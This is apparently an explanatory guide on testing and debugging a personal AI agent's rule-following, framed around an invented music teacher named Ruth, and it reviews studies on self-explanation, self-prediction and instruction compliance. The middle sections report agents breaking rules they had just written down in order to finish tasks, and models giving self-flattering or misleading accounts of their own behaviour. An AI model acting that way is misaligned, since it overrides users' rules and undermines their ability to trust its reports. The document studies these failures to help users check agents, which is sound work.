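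*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) describes a tool that lets users step through a simulation of their rules and points out problems such as conflicts between rules. In an exploratory study, it helped 15 people identify and understand faults. Palekar and colleagues proposed a simpler method they called interactive unit testing. For example, after a user writes a rule to lock the doors after 8 p.m., the program asks whether the doors should be locked at 9 p.m. If the user's answer doesn't match what the rule would do, either the answer or the rule is wrong. Palekar and colleagues did not test the idea, and they noted that the hard part is choosing a few questions that are likely to expose a mistake.

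Ruth can do a version of this herself before she relies on a new instruction. She makes up four or five situations and writes down what she thinks the agent will do in each. Then she gives the agent each one as if it were real, pasting in an invented email with a date. She asks for the exact reply it would send, if any, because a general description of how it would behave is only a self-report. If the agent tries to send an email through the connected account, her "Always ask" setting should hold it.

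She needs to write down her predictions before she sees the agent's answers, because the students' steady confidence suggests that almost any answer could seem, afterwards, to be what she expected. She also has to predict what the agent will do, which may differ from what she wants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked people to predict a language model's answers and instructed them, "Guess the robot's answer, not your own opinion".

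One case should be the ordinary one that Ruth had in mind when she wrote the rule. The others should test the kinds of situations where the studies found problems, so she tries a case where something repeats, one where something ends, and one that depends on a vague word in the rule. Ruth and the agent's replies are invented, but each reply is a plausible reading of her rule.

| Case | Ruth's prediction | Agent's reply |
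|---|---|---|
| 1. On Friday, a pupil's parent asks to move a lesson | "Ruth will reply on Monday" | As predicted |
| 2. An hour later, the same parent writes again | No reply | The same reply again |
| 3. On Friday, a stranger asks about lessons | "Ruth will reply on Monday" | "Ruth is at a festival until Sunday and will reply on Monday" |
| 4. Ruth comes home early, and a parent writes on Saturday evening | No reply | "Ruth will reply on Monday", because her calendar still shows the trip |
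| 5. On Tuesday 15 December, during a trip that ends on Wednesday, a parent writes | "Ruth will reply on Monday" | As predicted |

Case 2 is a contrast case, since it differs from case 1 only in that the parent has written before. It shows that Ruth had assumed each person would get only one reply, but hadn't said so. In case 4, the agent had to decide what "away" means and sensibly used her calendar, but she didn't know that her calendar now controlled her email.

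In case 5 her prediction was right, but the rule is still wrong. She expected "Monday" because that is what she wrote in the rule, and while writing down her prediction she saw that a parent would have to wait four days longer than necessary. She could have found this fault without running the agent. If she had written down what she wanted rather than what she expected, the mismatch would have looked like a mistake by the agent.

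Her second attempt is longer:

"While my calendar has an entry called 'Away', answer the first email from each current pupil's parent. Say only that I will reply on the first weekday after the entry ends. Don't send automatic replies to anyone else. Stop as soon as I delete the entry."

The new version has two drawbacks. Ruth has to remember to delete the entry if she comes home early, and a possible new pupil who writes on Friday hears nothing until Monday. She now knows about both and may decide to accept them. She should run the same five cases again, since a rewritten rule can fail in new ways. She should also add a case for the parent of a former pupil, because the agent now has to interpret the word "current".

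Five cases are a compromise, since working through them takes perhaps fifteen minutes. That is reasonable for a rule that sends messages in her name but too long for one about the font in her invoices. If she skips the check, she may have to find a fault later from its effects. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), 30 people spent a total of 84 hours repairing faulty rules in a simulated home. Those without special tools often couldn't fix the rules, even though the rules were close to correct at the start.

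Ruth needs only one case to start testing the ten o'clock rule, in which a parent asks for a Saturday lesson at nine. She should ask the agent to propose a response without booking anything, because no permission rule protects her calendar. If it proposes to accept, she can add "including pupils' lessons" to the rule and try again. If it still proposes to accept, unclear wording is no longer the likely explanation.

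## Asking the agent why it acted

Ruth needs about a quarter of an hour to work through test cases, but she can ask the agent why it booked a lesson at nine and get an answer in plain English within a few seconds. How much she can rely on that answer depends on how the software produces it. People have got useful answers to the same kind of question from much simpler software.

### A mail sorter with reasons that people could edit

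*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an approach called explanatory debugging, in which a program shows the user how it reached a prediction and the user corrects the program by changing that explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tried it out in EluciDebug, which looked like an email program and predicted which folder each message belonged in. A forerunner, the mail sorter described in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011), offered a menu of nine questions, such as why a message would go to one folder or why it wouldn't go to another, and let users edit the answers.

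Both programs used naive Bayes, a method that works by counting words. For each folder, it estimates how likely a given word is to turn up there:

probability of a word in a folder = (p + F) ÷ (sum of p for all known words + sum of F for all known words)

F is the number of times the word has appeared in messages already in that folder. The smoothing term p, usually 1, acts like an extra appearance of the word. Without it, a word that had never appeared in a folder would have a probability of zero there. The method multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a message, so a single zero would rule the folder out.

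Suppose the sorter knows 100 words. "Invoice" has appeared 9 times among the 200 words of Work mail and once among the 100 words of Home mail. To make the word count for more, the user drags its bar up for Work, which raises p for that word from 1 to 11.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "invoice" in Work | (1 + 9) ÷ (100 + 200) = 0.033 | (11 + 9) ÷ (110 + 200) = 0.065 |
| "invoice" in Home | (1 + 1) ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.010 | 0.010 |
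| Ratio of Work to Home | 3.3 | 6.5 |

The edit has the same effect as ten more occurrences of "invoice" in Work mail. The sorter's estimate also depends on the size of each folder. If Home holds three messages for every two in Work, a message whose only known word is "invoice" has a 69% chance of belonging in Work before the edit and an 81% chance after it.

If p stayed fixed, an edit like this would have less effect as mail accumulated. Once Work held 2,000 words, 90 of them "invoice", a p of 11 would raise the word's probability by only about a tenth. EluciDebug therefore increases p in step with the counts, so the user's correction keeps its effect.

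The program based its on-screen explanation on these same numbers. Each known word in a message appeared in the colour of the folder it made more likely, in a size that depended on the ratio. A bar chart below showed how many messages each folder held, and the program's confidence appeared last.

Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be sound (everything in them is true of the program) and complete (they leave out nothing important). They also wanted to avoid overwhelming people, which is hard to do with a complete explanation when a sorter uses thousands of words. So they simplified the sorter instead of the explanation. EluciDebug started with only the ten most informative words, after tests showed that using up to 50 did not make it more accurate.

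The other principles concern corrections. Explanations should be actionable, so users could add, remove or reweight words in the list that explained the sorter. Changes should be reversible, so users could undo as many as they liked with a button. The program should also honour every correction and show its effect, however small, so arrows marked each rise or fall in confidence and a grey background marked messages that had just switched folders.

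### What people learned from the explanations

The researchers tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by labelling whole messages. Everyone had half an hour to improve how their version sorted messages about hockey and baseball, starting with five labelled examples of each and 1,185 unsorted messages.

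Afterwards, participants took a paper test about a similar message sorter that had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis. For each of 12 new messages, they wrote down which topic the sorter would choose and why. A researcher who didn't know which version each person had used marked only the reasons, since anyone could get the topic right by guessing.

| What decided the prediction | Maximum | With explanations | Without |
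|---|---|---|---|
| A word obviously linked to the topic | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| A word with no obvious link to the topic | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| The number of messages in each folder | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The total is 52% higher with explanations, and about three-quarters of the difference comes from the words with no obvious link, where common sense fails and a person needs to see inside the program. However, people in the explanation group had a list of important words in front of them during the test, so the result shows that they could use such a list but is weaker evidence of what they would remember without it. The result is still useful because a real program can keep the list on the screen.

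Most people in both groups answered none of the questions about folder size correctly, even though EluciDebug showed a chart of folder sizes with every prediction. People can evidently miss a point even when the explanation is sound and complete. The 1.2-point difference between the groups on these questions could be due to chance.

People rated the version with explanations as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6) and did not find it noticeably harder to use. Several people in the group without explanations asked for much the same information, unaware that it existed. People who scored higher on the test also tended to end up with more accurate sorters, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and does not settle whether such edits reliably improve a learned model.

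### Whether understanding gives people more control

Using a program may correct only some of a person's wrong ideas about how it works. Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, followed eight office workers for six weeks as they used screens outside their managers' doors. Each screen showed an estimate of whether the manager was free to talk, based on sensor data such as typing and sound. The workers dropped some wrong ideas about what the system could sense, but their broader ideas about how it reached an estimate hardly changed, even when they saw contrary evidence.

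Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, found something similar with a music recommender that 62 people used at home over five days. Everyone learned how to operate it, and about half also had a 15-minute lesson on how it chose songs. The lesson gave people a sounder mental model, and the advantage lasted all five days. The others understood the recommender no better by the end, but they had become more confident that they understood it, and their average confidence rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

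The link between understanding and control was weaker. People whose mental models improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. Neither how well people understood the program at the end nor whether they had received the lesson predicted how satisfied they were with its playlists. A person gave the lesson, so the study shows that people can learn how a recommender works, but not whether the program could have taught them.

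The quality of the explanation matters as well. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. The least sound version gave a single reason, such as a song's loudness, for a choice that depended on many. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen this version. Three of the four people who scored highest for understanding had seen the most sound and most complete explanations. Only four or five people saw each version, so these results are hints at most.

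Everyone in that study also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have. One person had to reread the list of inputs to confirm that lyrics weren't on it. Ruth may make the same mistake about her agent by assuming, for instance, that it considered a pupil's age when it chose a lesson time.

An explanation can change people's minds even when it is false. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave nine students a transcript and told them that a computer had labelled each part of it. A researcher had actually done the labelling, and the team had then changed 30% of the labels at random. Before seeing any reasons for the labels, nearly all the students thought the computer looked for single keywords. After seeing labels with printed reasons, most adopted a more elaborate explanation, that the order of passages or combinations of words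 mattered. Five realised that the reasons involved probabilities, but the students still expected the computer to follow them like fixed rules.

The researchers wanted to know whether people's mental models could change, and found that they could. But no program had chosen those labels, so the students had developed a more detailed understanding of something that didn't exist. People who ask a language model to explain itself could be misled in the same way, because it can always generate reasons.

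### Why an agent's answer is different

EluciDebug took its explanation directly from the model. The same number made "invoice" large on the screen and sent the message to Work, so changing it changed both the explanation and the filing. A language model's explanation has no such link to the decision. When Ruth asks why the agent booked a lesson at nine, the software adds her question to the conversation so far, and the model generates more text. That text may be true or merely sound likely, and Ruth can't tell which from the wording.

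If Ruth asks about the booking in the conversation where the agent made it, the prompt may still contain her request, the parent's email and the tool calls, so the agent can probably report correctly what it did. It is less clear whether it can report why. If she asks in a new chat, the agent may not have this record, but it can still produce a reason.

Kulesza and colleagues suggest checking whether an explanation is sound by comparing it with the mathematics of the model. That is possible with a sorter that starts with ten words, but a user can't do it with a large language model, which has billions of numbers and no labels showing which ones produce the "10 a.m. rule".

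EluciDebug's way of explaining still works for other parts of an agent. Software that enforces a permission rule can show exactly which rule held an email for approval, because it had to find that rule to apply it. A log can show which tool calls ran and which saved memories were in the prompt. These displays can be sound but are incomplete, since a memory can be in the prompt without affecting the decision. For everything that depends on the model's judgement, the usual approach is to test whether its self-reports help predict what it does.

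### How well models predict their own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the broadest test of this kind, with nine evaluations covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking policy and giving in to users. It covers six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each of these three ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, making twelve entries in total.

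In each evaluation, researchers measured how often a model did something in a range of situations and asked the model to predict those rates. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, but its real rates varied.

The main measure was the correlation between predicted and actual rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's predictions tracked its behaviour perfectly across situations, and 0 would mean that they didn't help identify where it behaved worse. The researchers also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the behaviour of the model under test.

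| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

A model's answers about itself were almost useless when it had only a description to go on. Showing it the exact items helped, but it did about as well when asked about AI agents in general. The difference between the two scores, +0.24 and +0.28, is small enough to be chance. The best predictor in the study was the average measured behaviour of the other models, at +0.53, which involved no questions.

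Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave but know little about how they differ from one another. In support of this, when a model saw records of its own past behaviour, its predictions reached +0.19, while those of a separate model that read the same records reached +0.28.

Asking a model about itself did make the answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave themselves lower rates than they gave a generic agent, by about 15 percentage points when working from a description and 9 points when working from the exact items. On a test of ability, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher. The researchers added this analysis after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

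The study has other limits. In longer tasks, the models saw only the opening situation, and it is hard to forecast a long interaction from its first step. In some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was little distinctive about any one of them to predict. Similarity cannot explain the weak self-predictions about policy-breaking by agents, the behaviour closest to Ruth's problem. Models differed a great deal there, and self-reports from a description still reached only +0.08 at best. The leading models did not predict themselves detectably better than the small ones, but the comparison covered only four evaluations and could have missed a modest improvement.

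### Evidence that some self-reports are accurate

Other recent experiments are more encouraging. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini extra training on the choices of 100 invented decision-makers. One of them, Macbeth, was buying a flat and cared about five things, such as ceiling height. How much he cared about each was set at random and never stated in the training examples. After training, the models' new choices largely matched these hidden preferences.

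The researchers then asked the models how much weight they gave to each feature. The answers correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 for the larger model and 0.50 for the smaller. The same models without the extra training scored close to zero, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75. For GPT-4o, it also raised the correlation for preferences that the researchers had not trained in from 0.46 to 0.71, although a model can partly guess those weights from common sense.

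Plunkett and colleagues built on an experiment by Betley and others, also from 2025, who trained models to behave in particular ways, such as favouring risky options. The models could then describe these tendencies, although their training had never described them. In both studies, the training that created the behaviour may also have created a habit of describing it correctly. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models were examining themselves in any deeper sense.

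In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain individual decisions, which is closer to what Ruth wants. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as one of a patient who might have heart disease, and each model gave a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. Five other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a case that differed in at most two details, once with the explanation and once without it.

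The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they add 9 of the 30 points available, a gain of 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, so every model's explanations helped somewhat. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related case wrong.

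GPT-5.2 gave one of the misleading explanations. It was asked to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have expected it to go straight again.

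The predictors in that study were language models, and people may gain less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Newer models may explain themselves better, but the rise in confidence reflects how people respond to explanations. Ruth is likely to feel much surer after hearing a reason, whether or not it is the right one.

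People's written comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that clearly applied to the next question. People had trouble when the next question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some also dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

### How these findings fit together

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer to the same case. These provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, and a model's own explanation added between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models (+0.27 against +0.25). Both results suggest that most of a self-report is general knowledge that another capable model could have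 supplied.

The questions also differed. An explanation of one decision only has to work for very similar cases, and the model has the details of that decision in its prompt. A question about how often the model does something covers many situations that are not in its prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the model may not represent such a tendency anywhere when it answers. If so, "Why did you book this lesson?" is a more promising question than "How often do you ignore my rules?"

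A model's explanation may also be less accurate when the truth is unflattering. If a user asks whether it broke a rule, one answer makes it look better, which isn't the case if the question is whether Macbeth prefers high ceilings. Consistent with this, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the gain averaged 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes.

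Training might eventually make self-reports more reliable, as it did in work by Plunkett and colleagues. But when Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it. The improvement also did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

None of these studies gave agents a user's rules and memories, asked why they acted, and then removed the rule or memory they named to see whether the behaviour changed. That would be a more direct test, and until someone runs it, applying these results to an agent like Ruth's involves some guesswork.

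### Questions worth asking

An agent's answer is most useful when it gives Ruth something to look up or try. These questions are suggestions based on the findings above, and no study has tested them as a set.

| Question | Why it may help | How Ruth can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote the instruction or memory you relied on, and tell me where it is stored." | It leads her to text that exists outside the conversation | Look for the exact words in her settings |
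| "What one detail would have changed your decision?" | It asks for a criterion that she can apply to another case | Change only that detail and try again |
| "Why didn't you ask me first?" | The answer may point to a missing permission rule | Open the permission settings |
| "Which of these two requests is more likely to go wrong?" | Models did better at such comparisons (+0.22) than at direct questions about themselves (+0.04) | Try both requests |
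| "What might a capable AI assistant get wrong with this instruction?" | It avoids much of the flattering bias | Turn each suggested mistake into a test case |

The user should word her questions neutrally. "Why did you ignore my rule?" assumes that the agent ignored the rule, and an agent that leans towards agreement may simply accept that explanation and apologise. "Do you always follow my instructions?" invites a flattering answer. "Will you do it again?" doesn't help either, because a promise made in a chat is not a standing policy unless something stores it.

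To investigate the Schubert purchase, Ruth returns to the original conversation and asks which instruction or memory the agent used. It quotes "Ruth prefers the cheapest option", and she finds the same words in her saved memories. This confirms that the note exists but doesn't prove that it caused the purchase. She switches the note off and, in a new chat, asks the agent to suggest an edition without ordering it. If it now picks the edition the parent named, the explanation was probably right.

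The nine o'clock lesson has no such note to look up. The agent says it took the ten o'clock rule to cover Ruth's own appointments but not her pupils' lessons. This explanation is reasonable, and Ruth had already thought of it, but she had also considered that the agent might tend to agree to whatever people ask for. She therefore needs cases in which the two explanations predict different results.

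| Case | If the agent misread the rule | If it tends to say yes |
|---|---|---|
| A parent can do any time from nine on Saturday | It may offer nine | It offers ten or later, since nobody asked for nine |
| Ruth's dentist asks her to come at nine | It suggests a later time | It accepts |

She tries each case in a new chat, because in the old one the agent's explanation would be part of the prompt and might lead it to act consistently with what it had just said. She asks only for a proposal, so that nothing reaches her calendar. In this invented example, the agent offers the parent half past ten and accepts the dentist's appointment at nine. Both results are evidence against its explanation. The agent seems to apply the rule until somebody asks it to do otherwise, so adding "including pupils' lessons" may do little good. But she has run each case only once, and the agent might respond differently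 next time.

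## Testing whether the agent follows its written rules

Ruth's agent followed her ten o'clock rule with the parent and broke it with the dentist, but one run of each case isn't enough to estimate the rule's compliance rate, which is the share of the cases it covers in which the agent follows it. Her settings don't show this rate, and the agent's self-report is a poor guide to it, so she has to run more trials and count how many times the agent follows the rule.

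### Having a rule and following it

Once a rule is in the prompt, the model still has to recognise that it applies to the task and follow it through possibly dozens of tool calls, even when breaking it would be the quickest way to finish. A failure to follow the rule is the most puzzling for the user, because the settings page shows the rule and the agent may have repeated it.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in programming agents. In 32 very long transcripts of one person's work with such agents, they found 142 occasions when the person corrected the agent for going against a preference. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its temporary files before finishing. The other 123 supplied the rules and memories. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions, and the tasks never mentioned the preference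 being tested.

| What the agent had besides the task | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, as plain text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as plain text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, plus checks during the work | 70.1% |

Mem0 is a program that saves notes from past conversations and retrieves those that seem relevant. Some of its failures may be due only to retrieving the wrong notes. That can't explain the failures in the third row, where the agent had every rule in its prompt and still failed 45% of the checks. Leaving out the irrelevant rules made no real difference, so they were probably not the main problem. Zhou and colleagues noticed that an agent sometimes repeated a rule in its plan but didn't follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the job.

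These rates are probably worse than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose preferences that had caused one person repeated trouble, and agents already tended to break them. In the first row, agents passed nearly a third of the checks with no rule at all, so a user running a test can't take a pass as proof that the rule had any effect.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In one example, a payment needed two signatures but had only one. The agent could follow the rule by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back.

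| Where the rule appeared | Rule broken, no pressure to finish | Rule broken, with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document that the task pointed to | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The pressure consisted of instructions to finish the task and automatic messages that sent the agent back to work whenever it stopped early. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure, the agent had received the text of the rule before it first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read a sample of 98 such violations, and in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The agent usually gave the user's goal as its reason for breaking the rule.

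The models behind these averages differed widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. The study also left out the leading closed models, and every task with a rule forced the agent to choose between following the rule and finishing the job. Most of Ruth's errands don't force that choice, but the dentist's request did, because nine was the only time available.

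Ruth's custom instructions go into the prompt with her request, so they are probably closer to the first row than the second. A page of studio policies in her files would be closer to the second. Lee and colleagues did not test custom instructions, so this is an inference.

### Turning a correction into a check

Zhou and colleagues built a system, also called TellOnce, to narrow the gap. It runs alongside a programming agent without changing the agent's model.

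Suppose the user writes, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." One model call checks whether the message contains a correction. Another reads the recent conversation to work out what the user objected to, and must quote the user's exact words to support its interpretation. The system then decides whether the correction should last. It wouldn't save "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", because the user limited that to one job. It compares a lasting correction with its existing rules, then revises one or adds a new one.

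Next, TellOnce writes a check, which specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to examine and what counts as a violation. For the debug files, the check applies whenever a task may create files, and it examines the folder before the agent finishes. Ordinary code can check a few simple requirements, such as a word limit, but a language model has to judge the others. If the rule is clear but TellOnce can't write a reliable check, it gives the agent the rule as text only. If the rule is unclear, TellOnce leaves it switched off.

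TellOnce tests each check before relying on it. It writes three to nine examples, some that follow the rule, some that break it and at least one to which the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. TellOnce activates the check only if those labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant and shows them to the agent. It can check for violations before an action, after the agent produces a file and before the final reply. If it finds one, it can refuse the action or send the work back, up to three times per user message. This resembles an enforced rule, but when a second model checks for violations, enforcement depends on how well that model judges. If there is too little evidence to decide, the check blocks nothing.

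### Results on later tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether corrections carried over to new work. They used simulated users, each a language model with a hidden list of preferences, to correct the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and set new tasks with no further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, in which an agent answers a series of questions while its files change, and from the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference.

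| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | TellOnce's relevant rules, as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
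| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce also outperformed PGMem, the strongest rival memory system, in all six settings, by 3.0 to 42.3 percentage points. The agents completed their tasks about as well as before. In a separate test on programming tasks, where the feedback was about the quality of the work, TellOnce raised first-attempt scores by a little under two points.

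The checks reduced violations by about 15 points on ClawArena and by less than 3 on travel planning. In five of the six rows, replacing Mem0's notes with TellOnce's rules reduced violations more than adding the checks did. This is good news for people like Ruth, who can write a clear rule but can't build a checking system. The wording of the rules may not explain all of the improvement, since the two systems also differ in what they keep and how they select it.

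Even with checks, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference on 39% of the ClawArena questions. One question can involve several preferences, so the rate for any single preference would be lower.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, TellOnce makes extra model calls to learn rules, select them, check the work and ask for revisions. The rival systems didn't get a matching amount of computation, so some of TellOnce's advantage may come from the extra calls. Second, the same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the simulated users, carried out TellOnce's model-based checks and scored the final results. It scored the work without knowing which system had produced it, but a mistake that GPT-6 Luna tends to miss could get past both the check and the scoring.

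The researchers compared their simulated-user method with real corrections by five AI researchers, testing whether it would object at 790 points in those people's past work. It objected at 95% of the points where the person had made a correction and stayed silent at 94% of the points where the person had stayed silent. But when it objected at the right point, it identified the person's actual preference only 67% of the time. Nobody has yet shown that the system works for people who aren't programmers.

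Many rules also can't be checked. In a test with 31 clearly specified rules, TellOnce correctly declined to build checks for 19 because the evidence it had couldn't show whether the agent had complied. Of the other 12, only 8 got a check that passed all its trial examples.

The numbers also depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier version of the paper, *Getting Better at Working With You* (June 2026), called the system TRACE. It reported that violations on ClawArena tasks unlike those used for learning fell from 100% to 2.0%, which is far better than any result in the revised paper.

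### What happens as rules accumulate

Suppose an agent follows each of 20 rules 97% of the time, and that breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another. The chance that it follows all 20 in the same task is 0.97 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

So the agent breaks at least one rule in nearly half its tasks, although each rule looks reliable by itself. To follow all 20 in 95% of tasks, it would need to follow each one about 99.7% of the time. The same calculation applies to a single rule over time. If the agent follows Ruth's ten o'clock rule 97% of the time, the chance that it follows the rule on 20 requests in a row is also 54%.

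The assumption that failures are independent seems roughly right. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 rules at a time. The average correlation between failures on two rules was only 0.067, where 0 means no link and 1 means the rules always fail together. Once there were seven rules, GPT-5.5, the strongest model, followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Asking a model to plan first made no difference, and letting it correct itself or try five times let it handle only one or two more rules.

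The rules in that study were very artificial. One sample prompt, which most people would also fail, requires an essay about renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters.

Adding rules can also make an agent less likely to follow each one. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules about length, layout and words to use or avoid. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 5. The last column is calculated from Eliav's results, assuming the rules are independent and equally hard to follow.

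| Number of rules | Essays that broke no rule | Implied compliance rate per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | – |

If the rate had stayed at 99.4%, about 77% of the essays with 40 rules would have been perfect, instead of 24%. By 80 rules, the share of perfect essays was at or near zero for all five models. Eliav also tried four ways of laying out the rules and two places to put them. No layout was reliably better, and the better place varied from model to model, so there is no one layout or placement that users can rely on for every model.

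Figures for how many rules a model can follow have gone out of date quickly. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included about 69% of them. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, repeated the test in 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, and most did not begin to struggle until around 2,000. When given 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them.

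GPT-5.5 can keep track of 5,000 words yet fail with seven of Vasileva's rules, partly because the two tests are scored differently. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 words still leaves out 50, and Vasileva would have counted it as a failure. The kind of rule also matters. Once a word is in the report, the model has finished with that instruction, whereas an exact word count depends on every sentence. Vasileva found that compliance deteriorated fastest for rules a model has to track throughout its answer. No single safe limit on the number of rules therefore applies to every list.

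Models also miss many instructions in somewhat more ordinary tasks. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of instructions when given one alongside a maths problem, and 59% when given 20. GPT-5-mini fell from 94% to 21% on the same problems but did as well as Sonnet on programming tasks. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a 2025 test that used instructions from real agent applications, each containing many requirements. The best model then available met every requirement in fewer than 30% of the instructions.

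Ruth's position is better in one respect than these studies suggest, because they mostly apply every rule to every answer, whereas a rule about calendar bookings has no bearing on an order for sheet music. If she has 20 rules and only three apply to a task, an agent that follows each rule 97% of the time has a 0.97³, or 91%, chance of following all three. The agent still has to work out which three apply, and the other 17 might make it less likely to follow each one, so deleting rules she no longer needs is a simple precaution.

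### Long conversations

Compliance also falls as a conversation continues. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using rules that people had given chatbots in real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns."

| How the user gave the rules | Average fall in accuracy by turn 50 | Fall for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
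| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three rules, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Ten of the models were open-weight, and the best performer was Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, so the strongest current systems may do better. A language model marked the replies, and in a trial of its accuracy it wrongly failed about 12% of those that followed their rule. This could make all the scores somewhat low, but it doesn't obviously explain why they fell over time.

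When the simulated user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level and then fell again, faster than before. That suggests a recent instruction has more influence than an old one. Kutomanov describes two experiments that also suggest this. In a 2024 experiment, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points. In the 2026 experiment, compliance often returned to between 90% and 100% after the instruction was repeated.

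A long errand probably has a similar effect because each tool call adds text after the user's instructions, but none of these studies tested that directly. Users are better off starting a new chat for each errand, and restating any important rules when they can't avoid a long chat.

### A test that anyone can run

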